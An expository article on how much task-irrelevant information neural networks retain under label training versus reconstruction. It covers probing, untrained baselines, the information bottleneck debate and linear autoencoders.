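# What neural networks encode beyond their training target, with and without labels

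## Networks, training targets and irrelevant variation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's output for each example is close to a target value fixed in advance. Between input and output, the network computes a series of intermediate vectors, which often contain more information about the input than is needed to produce the output. A network that has learned to name the object in a photograph may still encode the colour of the wall behind it. Researchers disagree about how much of this extra information survives training. They also ask whether more of it survives in networks trained to predict labels or in networks trained to reproduce their input.

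### Layers, activations and loss

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe the most basic network design, the multilayer perceptron, which passes the input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output vector r by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to every entry of the result: r′ = f(Wr + b). The entries of r′ are the layer's activations.

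*Representation Learning*, a chapter of MIT course notes, distinguishes a network's weights from its activations. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations depend on the input. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input.

The weights start at random values. Training improves them by reducing a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the target. A common choice is the squared loss, which adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries of the output and the target. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The change in the parameters is Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. The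 procedure then repeats with another batch.

In its simplest form, the loss depends only on the network's output, so training changes the intermediate layers only as far as this improves the output. Training does not correct anything in those layers that has no effect on the output, unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

### Two networks, one set of images

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built a set of images in which every combination of shape, colour and texture appears equally often. They used ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and drew 100 versions of each combination at random positions and angles, for 100,000 images in all. The experimenter knows exactly what varies in such a set and how, which is never true of a collection of photographs.

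A supervised network receives a label with every image, here the name of the shape. It outputs a probability for each possible shape, and the target puts all the probability on the correct one. We can split such a network at any layer of interest into an encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and a head, which turns the representation into a prediction.

An autoencoder receives the same images and no labels. Its encoder turns the image into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The loss compares the copy with the original, pixel by pixel. According to the MIT notes, the task is trivial if the code is as long as the image, because both halves can pass the numbers through unchanged. Designers therefore usually make the code much shorter than the input, so that training has to find a compact description. For pictures of handwritten digits, the notes suggest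 that a compact code might hold the digit, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke. Rotation and thickness are irrelevant to identifying the digit.

### Irrelevant to what?

For the shape label, colour is task-irrelevant variation, because knowing an image's colour does not help anyone guess its shape. Achille and Soatto (2017) formalise this idea as a "nuisance" in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. A variable n is a nuisance for a label y if it affects the input and I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. They also prove that, for any discrete label, the input can be written as x = f(y, n), a deterministic function of the label and a nuisance independent of it. In the example, n collects colour, texture, position and angle, and f is the program that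 draws the picture.

Whether colour is irrelevant depends on the task. If the same images were labelled by colour, shape would be the nuisance. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't help the rat find its way through, but it becomes useful once the rat needs a good place to climb out. Without a task, irrelevance is undefined. *Visual Representations* (2014) argues that if nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data, since the task might turn out to be a question about a single pixel.

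Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on the statistics of the data set. Suppose half the triangles are red, with the rest split among the other colours, and each other shape has a different most common colour. Colour then helps predict shape, so it is no longer irrelevant, even though it has little to do with geometry.

The choice of loss also affects which inputs a network must distinguish. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, compares two inputs for which the probability of a given label is 0.55 and 0.95, respectively. If the loss counts only right and wrong answers, the best answer is the same for both, and a network can treat them alike without increasing its loss. If the loss scores the reported probability, the network has to distinguish them to minimize the loss.

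This definition can count a variable as a nuisance even when a network needs it. Suppose the label is whether two coin flips match. Either flip alone carries no information about the label, so it counts as a nuisance, but a network needs both flips to predict the label. A stricter test is whether a variable adds information about the label once the rest of the input is known. In the balanced set of images, colour is irrelevant to shape on both tests.

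### Why the two targets are not symmetrical

The autoencoder's target is the whole image, so it includes colour, which the shape network's target leaves out. A copy in the wrong colour raises the autoencoder's loss, as does a copy with the wrong shape. The code is computed from the image, so any information it holds about the image is also part of the autoencoder's target.

*VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models trained to predict the representation of a future observation, not the observation itself, contains a short derivation of the same point. Split the input into a signal s and a nuisance n, and let Z be the representation. Training by reconstruction maximises the log-probability of the input given Z, which splits into two terms:

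log p(s, n | Z) = log p(s | Z) + log p(n | s, Z).

The last term is largest when Z carries as much information about the nuisance as it can, so a representation that depends on s alone is suboptimal. This argument applies to the best possible representation with enough capacity to encode everything. A code too short for the whole image must lose some information, and what it loses depends on pixel error, regardless of any label.

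Training on labels has no matching term. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that networks often retain nuisances even though these do not help predict the label, so there is no incentive to keep them. This can happen because the lack of an incentive to keep a nuisance does not create an incentive to remove it.

For an autoencoder, then, "beyond the target" can only mean beyond a label that someone later applies to the code. A fair comparison has to use the same label for both networks, such as shape, and measure how much colour information each retains.

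The comparison should also hold the architecture fixed, as *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) did with AlexNet, an image classifier. The researchers trained decoders to rebuild images from the layers of a label-trained AlexNet with fixed weights. They then trained autoencoders of the same design, in which the AlexNet part could also change. The autoencoders had much lower reconstruction error from the higher layers, and the paper treats the gap as an estimate of how much image information is lost by training on labels. However, the error is measured over all pixels together, so it doesn't distinguish lost colour from lost outlines. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (2020), which makes a similar comparison, argues from a simple linear case that a classifier's layer should capture less of the input overall than an autoencoder's, but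 keep the aspects relevant to its task in relatively more detail.

### Present, readable, used

Suppose someone reports that the shape network "encodes colour". The report could mean any of three things:

- **Is colour present in the layer?** It is if the activations depend statistically on colour in any way at all.
- **Can a probe read it?** A probe is a small predictor trained on the frozen layer, and the answer may change with the kind of probe.
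- **Does the network use it?** It does if altering the colour information in the layer changes the output in the way that the account of its use predicts.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define a similar set of three properties and show that one can hold without the next.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) describes two networks that make the same predictions but encode different information. Let the input be a pair (U, V), where U is shape and V is colour, and let the label depend only on U. The first network's representation is U, which omits colour, and its head computes the prediction a(U). The second network's representation is (U, V), so a probe can read colour from it perfectly, but its head also computes a(U) and ignores V. Because the two networks make identical predictions on every image,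 they have identical loss under any loss function.

Accuracy, or any other test of inputs against outputs, therefore cannot by itself establish what a layer retains, so finding out also requires examining the network's internals. The construction proves only that both networks can exist. Experiments are needed to find out which of them training tends to produce.

Information can also be present without being readable. Baker and colleagues mention an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key and the means to decrypt it. In an example from Su and Zhang, M is a standard normal variable and a layer stores M². This gives the size of M but not its sign, so the best guess of M under squared error is always zero, which is no better than guessing without the layer. The result depends on what one tries to recover, though, since a probe for the size of M would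 succeed.

The claim that a network's activations contain some piece of information can be nearly empty. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, give different internal representations to different input texts, both at random initialization and after training. Billions of tests on six models found no two texts with the same representation, and the paper's algorithm rebuilds the exact input from the activations. In this sense, such a model retains everything in its input, relevant or not. Comparisons of what networks encode are informative only if they specify a class of probes or test whether the networks use the information.

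### The untrained baseline

A probe may be able to read colour from the shape network even if training didn't put it there, because a layer with random weights scrambles the pixels without erasing the differences between them. Hermann and Lampinen tested untrained networks and found that a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet (a convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image). On a second set of images, which showed large letters made of small ones, a linear probe on that layer identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance.

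Training made the feature used as the label easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. Without the untrained network for comparison, an experimenter who decoded colour well above chance from a shape classifier might have concluded that the classifier had learned colour, when training had made colour harder to decode.

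Other set-ups give similar results. In a synthetic experiment in Sevetlidis's *Bayes-Sufficient Representations*, predicting the class label did not require one five-valued variable. A probe for that variable scored 35% on a random encoder, 31% on a wide encoder trained on the class and 20%, the chance level, on a narrow one. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) reports that a decoder rebuilt images with less error from an untrained classifier than from a trained one, though with clearly more error than an autoencoder did.

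Comparison with an untrained baseline can also show that training made a property easier to read. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a study of small models that learn arithmetic, probes could read some remainders from the raw input digits, without any training of the model. But the leading digit of a number computed from the input was easier to read from the trained encoder than from a random one.

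*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It says that probes, like several other methods, can produce plausible findings on random networks, and recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with randomized weights. Following that recommendation here means comparing three networks: one trained on shape, one trained to reconstruct, and one untrained.

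### Why it matters

Transfer learning reuses a trained network for a new task that has few labels, and it works less well if the earlier training suppressed information the new task needs. Information that remains can compromise privacy when a system sends a layer's activations to a server instead of the photograph. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify faces by gender and could infer race from its last layer with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common category.

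In interpretability research, a successful probe can be mistaken for an explanation of how the network works. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

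## Does training on labels compress the input?

Probes can detect tense in a network whose task doesn't require it, and race in a network trained only to predict gender. Naftali Tishby, who developed the information bottleneck theory of deep learning with several colleagues, argued that a network trained on labels first learns to predict them and then loses much of this extra information about the input. Testing this requires measuring the information in a layer, and most of the dispute about the theory is over what those measurements captured.

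### Counting bits

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out its value. Eight equally likely values need three questions, so the entropy is 3 bits. In these terms, the mutual information of the previous section is a difference between two entropies:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average entropy that X still has for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it comes out the same whichever of the two one starts from.

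*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) relies on two properties of mutual information. Relabelling a variable's values one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged, so it does not matter which unit of a layer carries which information. Processing also cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), which is the data-processing inequality.

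Each layer of a network computes its activations from the layer before. For an input X, a label Y and layers T₁, T₂ and so on, the inequality therefore gives two chains:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(T₁; Y) ≥ I(T₂; Y) ≥ …

H(X) ≥ I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ …

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) point out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that if one layer loses information about the label, no later layer can recover it. But the chains of inequalities compare the layers of one network at one moment, so they don't show that a given layer holds less information about the input after training than before, which is the theory's claim. A network that passes on all the information also satisfies the inequalities, with equality throughout.

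A representation T is sufficient for the label if I(T; Y) = I(X; Y), meaning it keeps all the information the input has about the label. It is minimal sufficient if it is also a function of every other sufficient representation. It then keeps the least information about the input, I(X; T), of any sufficient representation.

### Two shapes and two colours

In the smallest version of the earlier coloured-shapes example, each input is a circle or a square, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely and shape as the label. The input X has 2 bits of entropy. The label Y has 1 bit, and the input determines it, so I(X; Y) = 1 bit.

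A code that records only the shape holds 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, so it is minimal sufficient. An exact copy of the input holds 2 bits about the input and the same 1 bit about the label, so it is sufficient but not minimal. A full copy is always sufficient, and Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, gives this as the reason for also requiring minimality.

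The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A head can bring this loss to zero with either code, so the loss does not favour one over the other, as with Sevetlidis's pair of networks, one of which stored colour and one of which did not. If training tends to produce one of the codes, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as the starting weights or the path that gradient descent takes from them.

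The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, puts a price on every bit about the input. It asks for the code that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how many bits about the input a bit about the label is worth. Four simple codes score as follows:

| Code | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (the same for every input) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
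| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Full copy | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |

The best code is the one with the lowest score. The shape code scores 1 lower than the full copy for any β, and it scores lower than the constant code when β is above 1. When β is below 1, the constant code, which records nothing, is best, because a bit about the label lowers the score by less than the bit of input it requires raises it.

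When β is above 1, no code scores lower than the shape code, even if it involves chance. Since T depends on the label only through the input, I(X; T) is at least as large as I(T; Y), so the score is at least (1 − β) I(T; Y). Because 1 − β is negative, this bound is lowest when I(T; Y) reaches its maximum of 1 bit. The bound is then 1 − β, which is the shape code's score.

Because the input completely determines the label here, changing β only switches the optimal representation between keeping no information about the input and keeping just enough to determine the label. With noisy labels, different values of β give different tradeoffs between compression and prediction. The loss in ordinary training on labels has no term that penalizes keeping information about the input. The bottleneck theory of deep learning in effect claims that gradient descent behaves as if the loss had such a term.

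### The claim that networks fit and then compress

Compression might help a network generalise, that is, perform well on inputs outside its training set. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that compression is necessary for generalisation, based on a bound on estimation error. If a representation can take K different values and I(T; Y) is estimated from n training examples, the bound is proportional to K divided by the square root of n. A representation with I(X; T) bits about the input has, in effect, 2 to the power I(X; T) values, so each extra bit doubles the bound. This limits the worst-case error for networks with compressed representations, but it does not show that other networks must generalise badly.

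According to the same paper, there was no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best trade-off. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small network came very close to it.

The inputs were 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, with each digit standing for a point on a sphere. The label was a yes-or-no property that stays the same when the sphere turns. The patterns fall into 64 groups, each made up of patterns that can be rotated into one another, and for labels of this kind the group is a minimal sufficient code. At most 6 of the input's 12 bits could therefore matter to any such label, and the input carried about 1 bit of information about the label used.

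The network had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, without a penalty to encourage compression. They then divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and replaced every activation with its bin. This let them directly calculate the mutual information between a layer's binned activations and the input, and between those activations and the label.

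They did this for 50 networks with different random starts. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further epochs, their measured information about the input fell. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label in this second phase, which the paper likens to overfitting. The exception was the first hidden layer of the deeper networks, which had as many units as the input had digits (12) and lost no information.

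Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, the average gradient is large compared with its variation from batch to batch, so the weights move steadily towards a lower loss. After about 350 epochs the variation dominates, and the weights wander among settings that fit the labels about equally well. They argued that this wandering maximises H(X | T), the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the layer's activations T are known. Since H(X) is fixed, that would minimise I(X; T).

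### Saturating units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, an update of a 2018 conference paper). They then replaced tanh with the widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x), and the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU with a different estimator.

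A network with a single hidden unit shows where the difference comes from. The input X is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the activation is tanh(wX), with weight w. The range from −1 to 1 is divided into 30 bins. The input determines the bin, so the measured information equals the entropy of the bin, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of landing in bin i.

For very small w, the activations fall near the middle and occupy few bins. As w grows they spread out, and the measured information rises. It falls again once the unit starts to saturate. The outermost bins begin at ±0.933, which tanh reaches when wX is about ±1.7. About 9% of inputs land in these two bins when w = 1, and about 99% when w = 100. The measured information then approaches 1 bit, because the inputs are split almost evenly between two bins. Tanh networks tend to go through the same rise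 and fall during training, since they start with small weights and must saturate some of their units to compute most functions of interest.

The tanh unit itself loses no information about X, because tanh is one-to-one and the exact activation determines X for any nonzero w. The loss happens in the binning. A ReLU unit does merge inputs, because it outputs zero for every negative number, but its measured information keeps rising with w as the positive half of the inputs spreads over a wider range. In this small model, the measured compression therefore appears in the tanh unit, which preserves all the information about its input, and not in the ReLU unit, which discards some.

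Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in gradient descent causes the compression. They removed it by training networks on the whole data set at every step, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from steady to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress. Their theoretical objection is that random wandering increases uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with, whereas H(X | T) measures uncertainty about the input to one network with one set of weights.

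Compression did not go together with generalisation either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed the input but still overfitted. Linear networks, which have no activation function to saturate, showed no compression whether they generalised well or badly.

The most direct experiment on task-irrelevant variation trained a linear network to match the output of a fixed "teacher" network, which used 30 of the 100 inputs and ignored the other 70. The researchers calculated the layer's information about the inputs exactly, assuming a fixed amount of noise in the layer. Total information about the input did not fall. Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

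A layer can gain information about the input overall and still lose information about the part that the task ignores. This fits the probe results of Hermann and Lampinen, in which training on one feature made the others harder to decode. The total information a layer carries about the input, I(X; T), is therefore the wrong measure of what happens to colour in a shape classifier.

### The reply from Tishby's side

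Ravid Shwartz-Ziv (spelled "Schwartz-Ziv" in the 2017 paper) argued in a doctoral thesis supervised by Tishby, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), that the ReLU result came from the way it was measured. Tanh activations always lie between −1 and 1, but ReLU activations have no upper limit, and their scale differs between layers and changes during training. Saxe and colleagues had used one set of 100 bins that extended to the largest activation any layer reached during training. A layer whose activations started small would occupy few of those bins at first, and it would seem to gain information just because its activations grew.

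The thesis also reviews results from other groups that let the measurement adapt. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted it to each layer and epoch and found that networks without saturating units sometimes compress, depending on their starting weights. Elad and colleagues (2018) found no compression in ReLU networks that learned MNIST from the plain cross-entropy loss, but they did find it when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Chelombiev and colleagues also saw strong compression with such a penalty. Weight decay is common, so many real networks may compress their input. In these results, though, the compression comes partly from a term that the designer added to the loss, not from the labels alone.

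Darlow and Storkey (2020), also covered in the thesis's review, studied large image networks. They estimated a layer's information about the input using a model that generates images from the layer's activations, and found that this information rose briefly and then fell for longer. At the point of greatest compression, the generated images varied more in ways unrelated to the class. This is better evidence of lost nuisance information than a fall in the total, because it shows which differences disappeared. However, the study found the same rise and fall in autoencoders, which are trained without labels, so a fall in measured information is not specific to training on labels.

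The thesis cites a positive correlation between accuracy and the compression of the last layer. It also argues that compressing the input by one bit helps generalisation as much as doubling the number of training examples. Neither point conflicts with the finding that some networks generalised without compressing. If the argument is right, compression is one way to generalise well, but not necessarily the only way.

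*A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability* (Lan and Barner, 2020) traces the controversy to the different statistical models each group used for a layer, which were based on bins, a smooth bump around each activation, or added noise. In most of these networks, the mutual information between the input and a layer cannot change, so a better estimator would not settle the matter.

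### Why the true value does not move

An exact real number takes infinitely many bits to specify, and a one-to-one function preserves all of them. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) applies this to networks without internal randomness. It proves that if the inputs vary continuously and the units use tanh, the similar sigmoid function or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero), then I(X; T) is infinite in the hidden layers for almost every choice of weights. This is true even of narrow layers, because a single unit can hold infinitely many digits.

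For a finite set of n equally likely inputs, I(X; T) is finite and equals log₂ n unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations. With strictly increasing functions such as tanh, that happens only for a vanishingly small set of weights. For the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 experiment, the true value is therefore 12 bits in every hidden layer, before and after training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at this value. The fall measured with 30 bins is therefore not a fall in mutual information. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that transformers never map different texts to the same activations leads to the same conclusion for language models.

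The theorem does not apply to ordinary ReLU units or to binary units, which output only 0 or 1, because both can map different inputs to the same output. With binary units, I(X; T) is finite but changes only in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot use it as a loss.

Amjad and Geiger raise a further problem that would remain even if the numbers were finite. Mutual information does not depend on how a layer arranges the information it holds. In the example of shapes and colours, suppose one code stores the shape bit and the colour bit, while another stores the colour bit and a bit for whether shape and colour "match", with circle paired with red and square with blue. Both hold 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the bottleneck objective scores them equally. A head can read shape directly from one bit of the first code, but with the second it has to combine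 both bits, and no weighted sum of them gives the shape. The objective also does not measure whether a little noise would turn one class into another.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged part of this difficulty, that mutual information alone cannot tell a simple rule from a random one. They proposed noise as a solution. If the network outputs probabilities instead of certainties, an input's distance from the boundary between classes affects the mutual information.

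### Clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues added noise, in the form of a small random number, to the output of every hidden unit during both training and use, so that I(X; T) became finite and depended on the weights. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the advantage is that noise that is part of the network's operation ties the measured information to the representations the network learns.

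A network with added noise is a fair stand-in for an ordinary one only if the noise does little harm. On MNIST, networks without noise averaged 50 errors on the validation images. Networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 also averaged 50 errors, while those with 0.1 averaged 51 and those with 0.5 averaged 2,200. At the low noise levels, the representations were also similar to those of the ordinary network.

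In a noisy network, mutual information measures how well one can tell inputs apart despite the noise. The paper illustrates this with a single unit and four inputs, of which −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. If the four activations stay well apart, the unit transmits 2 bits. If training pulls the first class's three activations together until the noise makes them indistinguishable, the unit transmits only whether the input came from the group of three or the group of one, which is about 0.8 bits.

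The full-sized experiments followed this pattern. Some noisy networks compressed during training and others did not, but in all of them the measured information fell when the clusters tightened and rose when they spread out. Ordinary networks without noise also drew inputs of the same class together, and the old binned estimate tracked this clustering. The 2017 paper had observed a real change in how closely the networks grouped inputs, not a loss of information.

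The distinction matters for what a classifier keeps. When its representations of circle images move closer together, the difference between a red circle and a blue one shrinks but need not vanish, so a precise enough probe could still read colour. This applies even to neural collapse, an extreme case in which the last layer maps the training images of each class to nearly the same point.

The size of a cluster also means little without something to compare it with. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but differ in measured information. For instance, multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, but a fixed amount of assumed noise now blurs the layer less, so it seems to hold more information. When noise is present during training, the activations can't be rescaled freely, because their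 scale affects how well the network performs.

Designers can train a network to compress its input by making the layers noisy and adding a penalty on I(X; T), or on a bound that is easier to compute, to the loss. Several groups have trained good classifiers this way. Amjad and Geiger attribute this success to the groups' changes to the original objective, including the noise, rather than to the bottleneck principle itself. Saxe and colleagues limit their criticism to ordinary networks without noise.

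### Classifiers that discard nothing until the end

Even with clustering, networks may effectively discard irrelevant detail and may need to do so to classify well. Invertible networks are the hardest case for that view to explain. In 2018, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon introduced one called i-RevNet, which is designed so that the input can be reconstructed from any hidden layer, whatever the weights.

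A common way to build an invertible layer is to split its input into two halves, a and b, and output b and a + F(b), where F can be any function, including a small neural network. Because the output contains b, one can recompute F(b) and subtract it to recover a, so F itself does not have to be invertible. A stack of such layers can compute complicated features without losing any information about the input.

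Alomrani notes that I(X; T) is then the same in every layer and throughout training. Networks of this kind have still matched the best results of their time on standard benchmarks, so a classifier can generalise without discarding information in its hidden layers. The network loses information in the final step, when it chooses a class. Any classifier must lose information there, since a choice among 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits.

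Alomrani also argues that residual networks are evidence against the theory. These networks add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass a potential bottleneck. This objection is weaker. If the sum after each bypass is counted as the layer, each layer again depends only on the one before it, and the data-processing inequality applies. A bypass makes it easier for the network to keep information but does not guarantee that it will.

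Shwartz-Ziv hypothesizes that invertible networks gradually separate the relevant components of the input from the irrelevant ones, so that the final step can drop the irrelevant ones. This may well be right, but it changes the theory, because the hidden layers would then rearrange information so that a simple head can find the label, and mutual information does not measure rearrangement.

### Observers with limited computing power

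Some researchers still think that learning involves some form of compression. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the information-theoretic view insightful and think that something like it will probably hold. They leave open how architecture and training produce the compression, and what makes it more or less successful. They also mention attempts to take into account how much computation is required.

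One such attempt starts from the gap between what a string of numbers determines and what anyone can work out from it. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead consider an observer who can only run programs that finish within a time limit. Each program P assigns probabilities to the possible data X, and the best one minimises

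|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with its help. For the best program, the authors call the second term the time-bounded entropy, which is the part of the data that stays unpredictable. They call the length of the program the epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that the observer can learn.

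Pseudorandom numbers show how far this departs from the standard measure. A generator might stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million binary digits. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic computing time and no access to the seed, the entropy is close to a million bits, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The deterministic generator has therefore increased the entropy for this observer, which would be impossible for an observer with unlimited computing time.

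Computation can also make information easier to extract. For tasks such as image classification, the paper defines a conditional version of its measures, which captures how unpredictable the label remains to an observer who sees the image. An encrypted image, like the encrypted file mentioned earlier, still determines its label, so the label's ordinary conditional entropy is zero. But a time-limited observer without the key can only guess the label until the image is decrypted. A trained classifier similarly makes the class easier to read from its later layers than from the pixels, even though I(T; Y) cannot rise from one layer to the next.

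Finzi and colleagues designed the measures to compare data sets. Applying them to hidden layers would take further work and would not remove the difficulty with invertible classifiers. Running i-RevNet backwards takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so an observer with the weights and a modest time limit can recover the whole image. To count such a layer as compressed, one would have to restrict the observer much more severely, for example to weighted sums of the activations. The definitions allow any class of functions in place of the time limit, but the result would then depend on the class chosen, just as probing results depend on the probe.

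## What a linear network keeps under each objective

How much information a layer seems to hold depends on what we assume about the observer. This is less of a problem in linear networks, because we can solve for their weights and see which inputs reach the hidden layer. A linear network has no nonlinear function between its layers, so two matrix multiplications in a row equal a single one, and adding layers does not let the network compute anything new. But two linear networks with the same output can still have different hidden layers.

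### One unit for two variables

Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers with mean zero, a signal s with variance 1 and a nuisance n with variance 9. The label equals s. In a photograph, s could be a fine detail that identifies the object, and n the brightness of the background. The network has one hidden unit, whose activation is the code z = as + bn.

Let p be the share of the code's variance that comes from s, so p = a²/(a² + 9b²). The best linear guess of s from z accounts for a fraction p of the variance of s, and the best guess of n accounts for a fraction 1 − p of the variance of n. The mean squared errors are therefore

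label error = 1 − p,

reconstruction error = (1 − p) + 9p = 1 + 8p.

Training on the label raises p to 1, which makes the code a multiple of s. Training on reconstruction instead lowers p to 0, so the autoencoder's code is a multiple of n and holds no information about the label. The remaining reconstruction error is 1, from the missing s, whereas a code for s would leave an error of 9.

The autoencoder's solution is an instance of principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method that finds a dataset's principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) traces the connection to papers by Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989). *A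 solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves that the best linear autoencoder with a single unit encodes the inputs along the first principal component, whatever their distribution.

With several units, a linear autoencoder learns the space that the top principal components span, but not the individual components. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that if the encoder mixes its units in any reversible way, the decoder can undo the mixing, so the loss stays the same. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the loss depend on the mixing, and the network then learns the components themselves.

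PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on the units of measurement. Recording n in units ten times as large would reduce its variance from 9 to 0.09, and the autoencoder would keep s instead, even though every mutual information in the problem would be unchanged. What a narrow autoencoder keeps therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for each input.

### The switch at λ = 1/8

A network can also train on both targets at once, with a loss equal to the label error plus λ times the reconstruction error. The two pure codes compare as follows:

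| Code | Label error | Reconstruction error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 0 | 9 | 9λ |
| n only | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |

The totals are equal when 9λ = 1 + λ, or λ = 1/8. Below that value the best code is s, and above it the best code is n. Mixed codes never do better, because the total loss for any p is 1 + λ + (8λ − 1)p, a straight line whose lowest point is at one end. The best code therefore switches abruptly, from only the signal at λ = 0.12 to only the nuisance at λ = 0.13.

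Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, solved the same problem for any number of inputs, labels and units. Their loss is

‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖².

The columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the labels. V is the encoder, W is the label head, Z is the decoder, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. For a given encoder, the best head and the best decoder are ordinary least-squares regressions on the code. Substituting these into the loss leaves a problem in V alone. The solution for a code with K units uses the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the labels with λ times the inputs. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.

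In the two-variable example, the eigenvalues are 1 + λ for s and 9λ for n. Each eigenvalue is how much the loss falls when a unit encodes that variable, so the theorem gives the same switch at λ = 1/8. The general solution becomes least-squares regression on the labels as λ goes to zero, and PCA as λ grows without limit. The best code is the same for every λ only if the K leading directions for the inputs and for the labels span the same space. Balestriero and LeCun never found this condition fully met in practice.

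Adding a second unit removes the conflict in the example. One unit can encode s and the other n, which makes both errors zero for any λ. If the network trains on the label alone, one unit is enough, and the loss does not determine what the second unit encodes.

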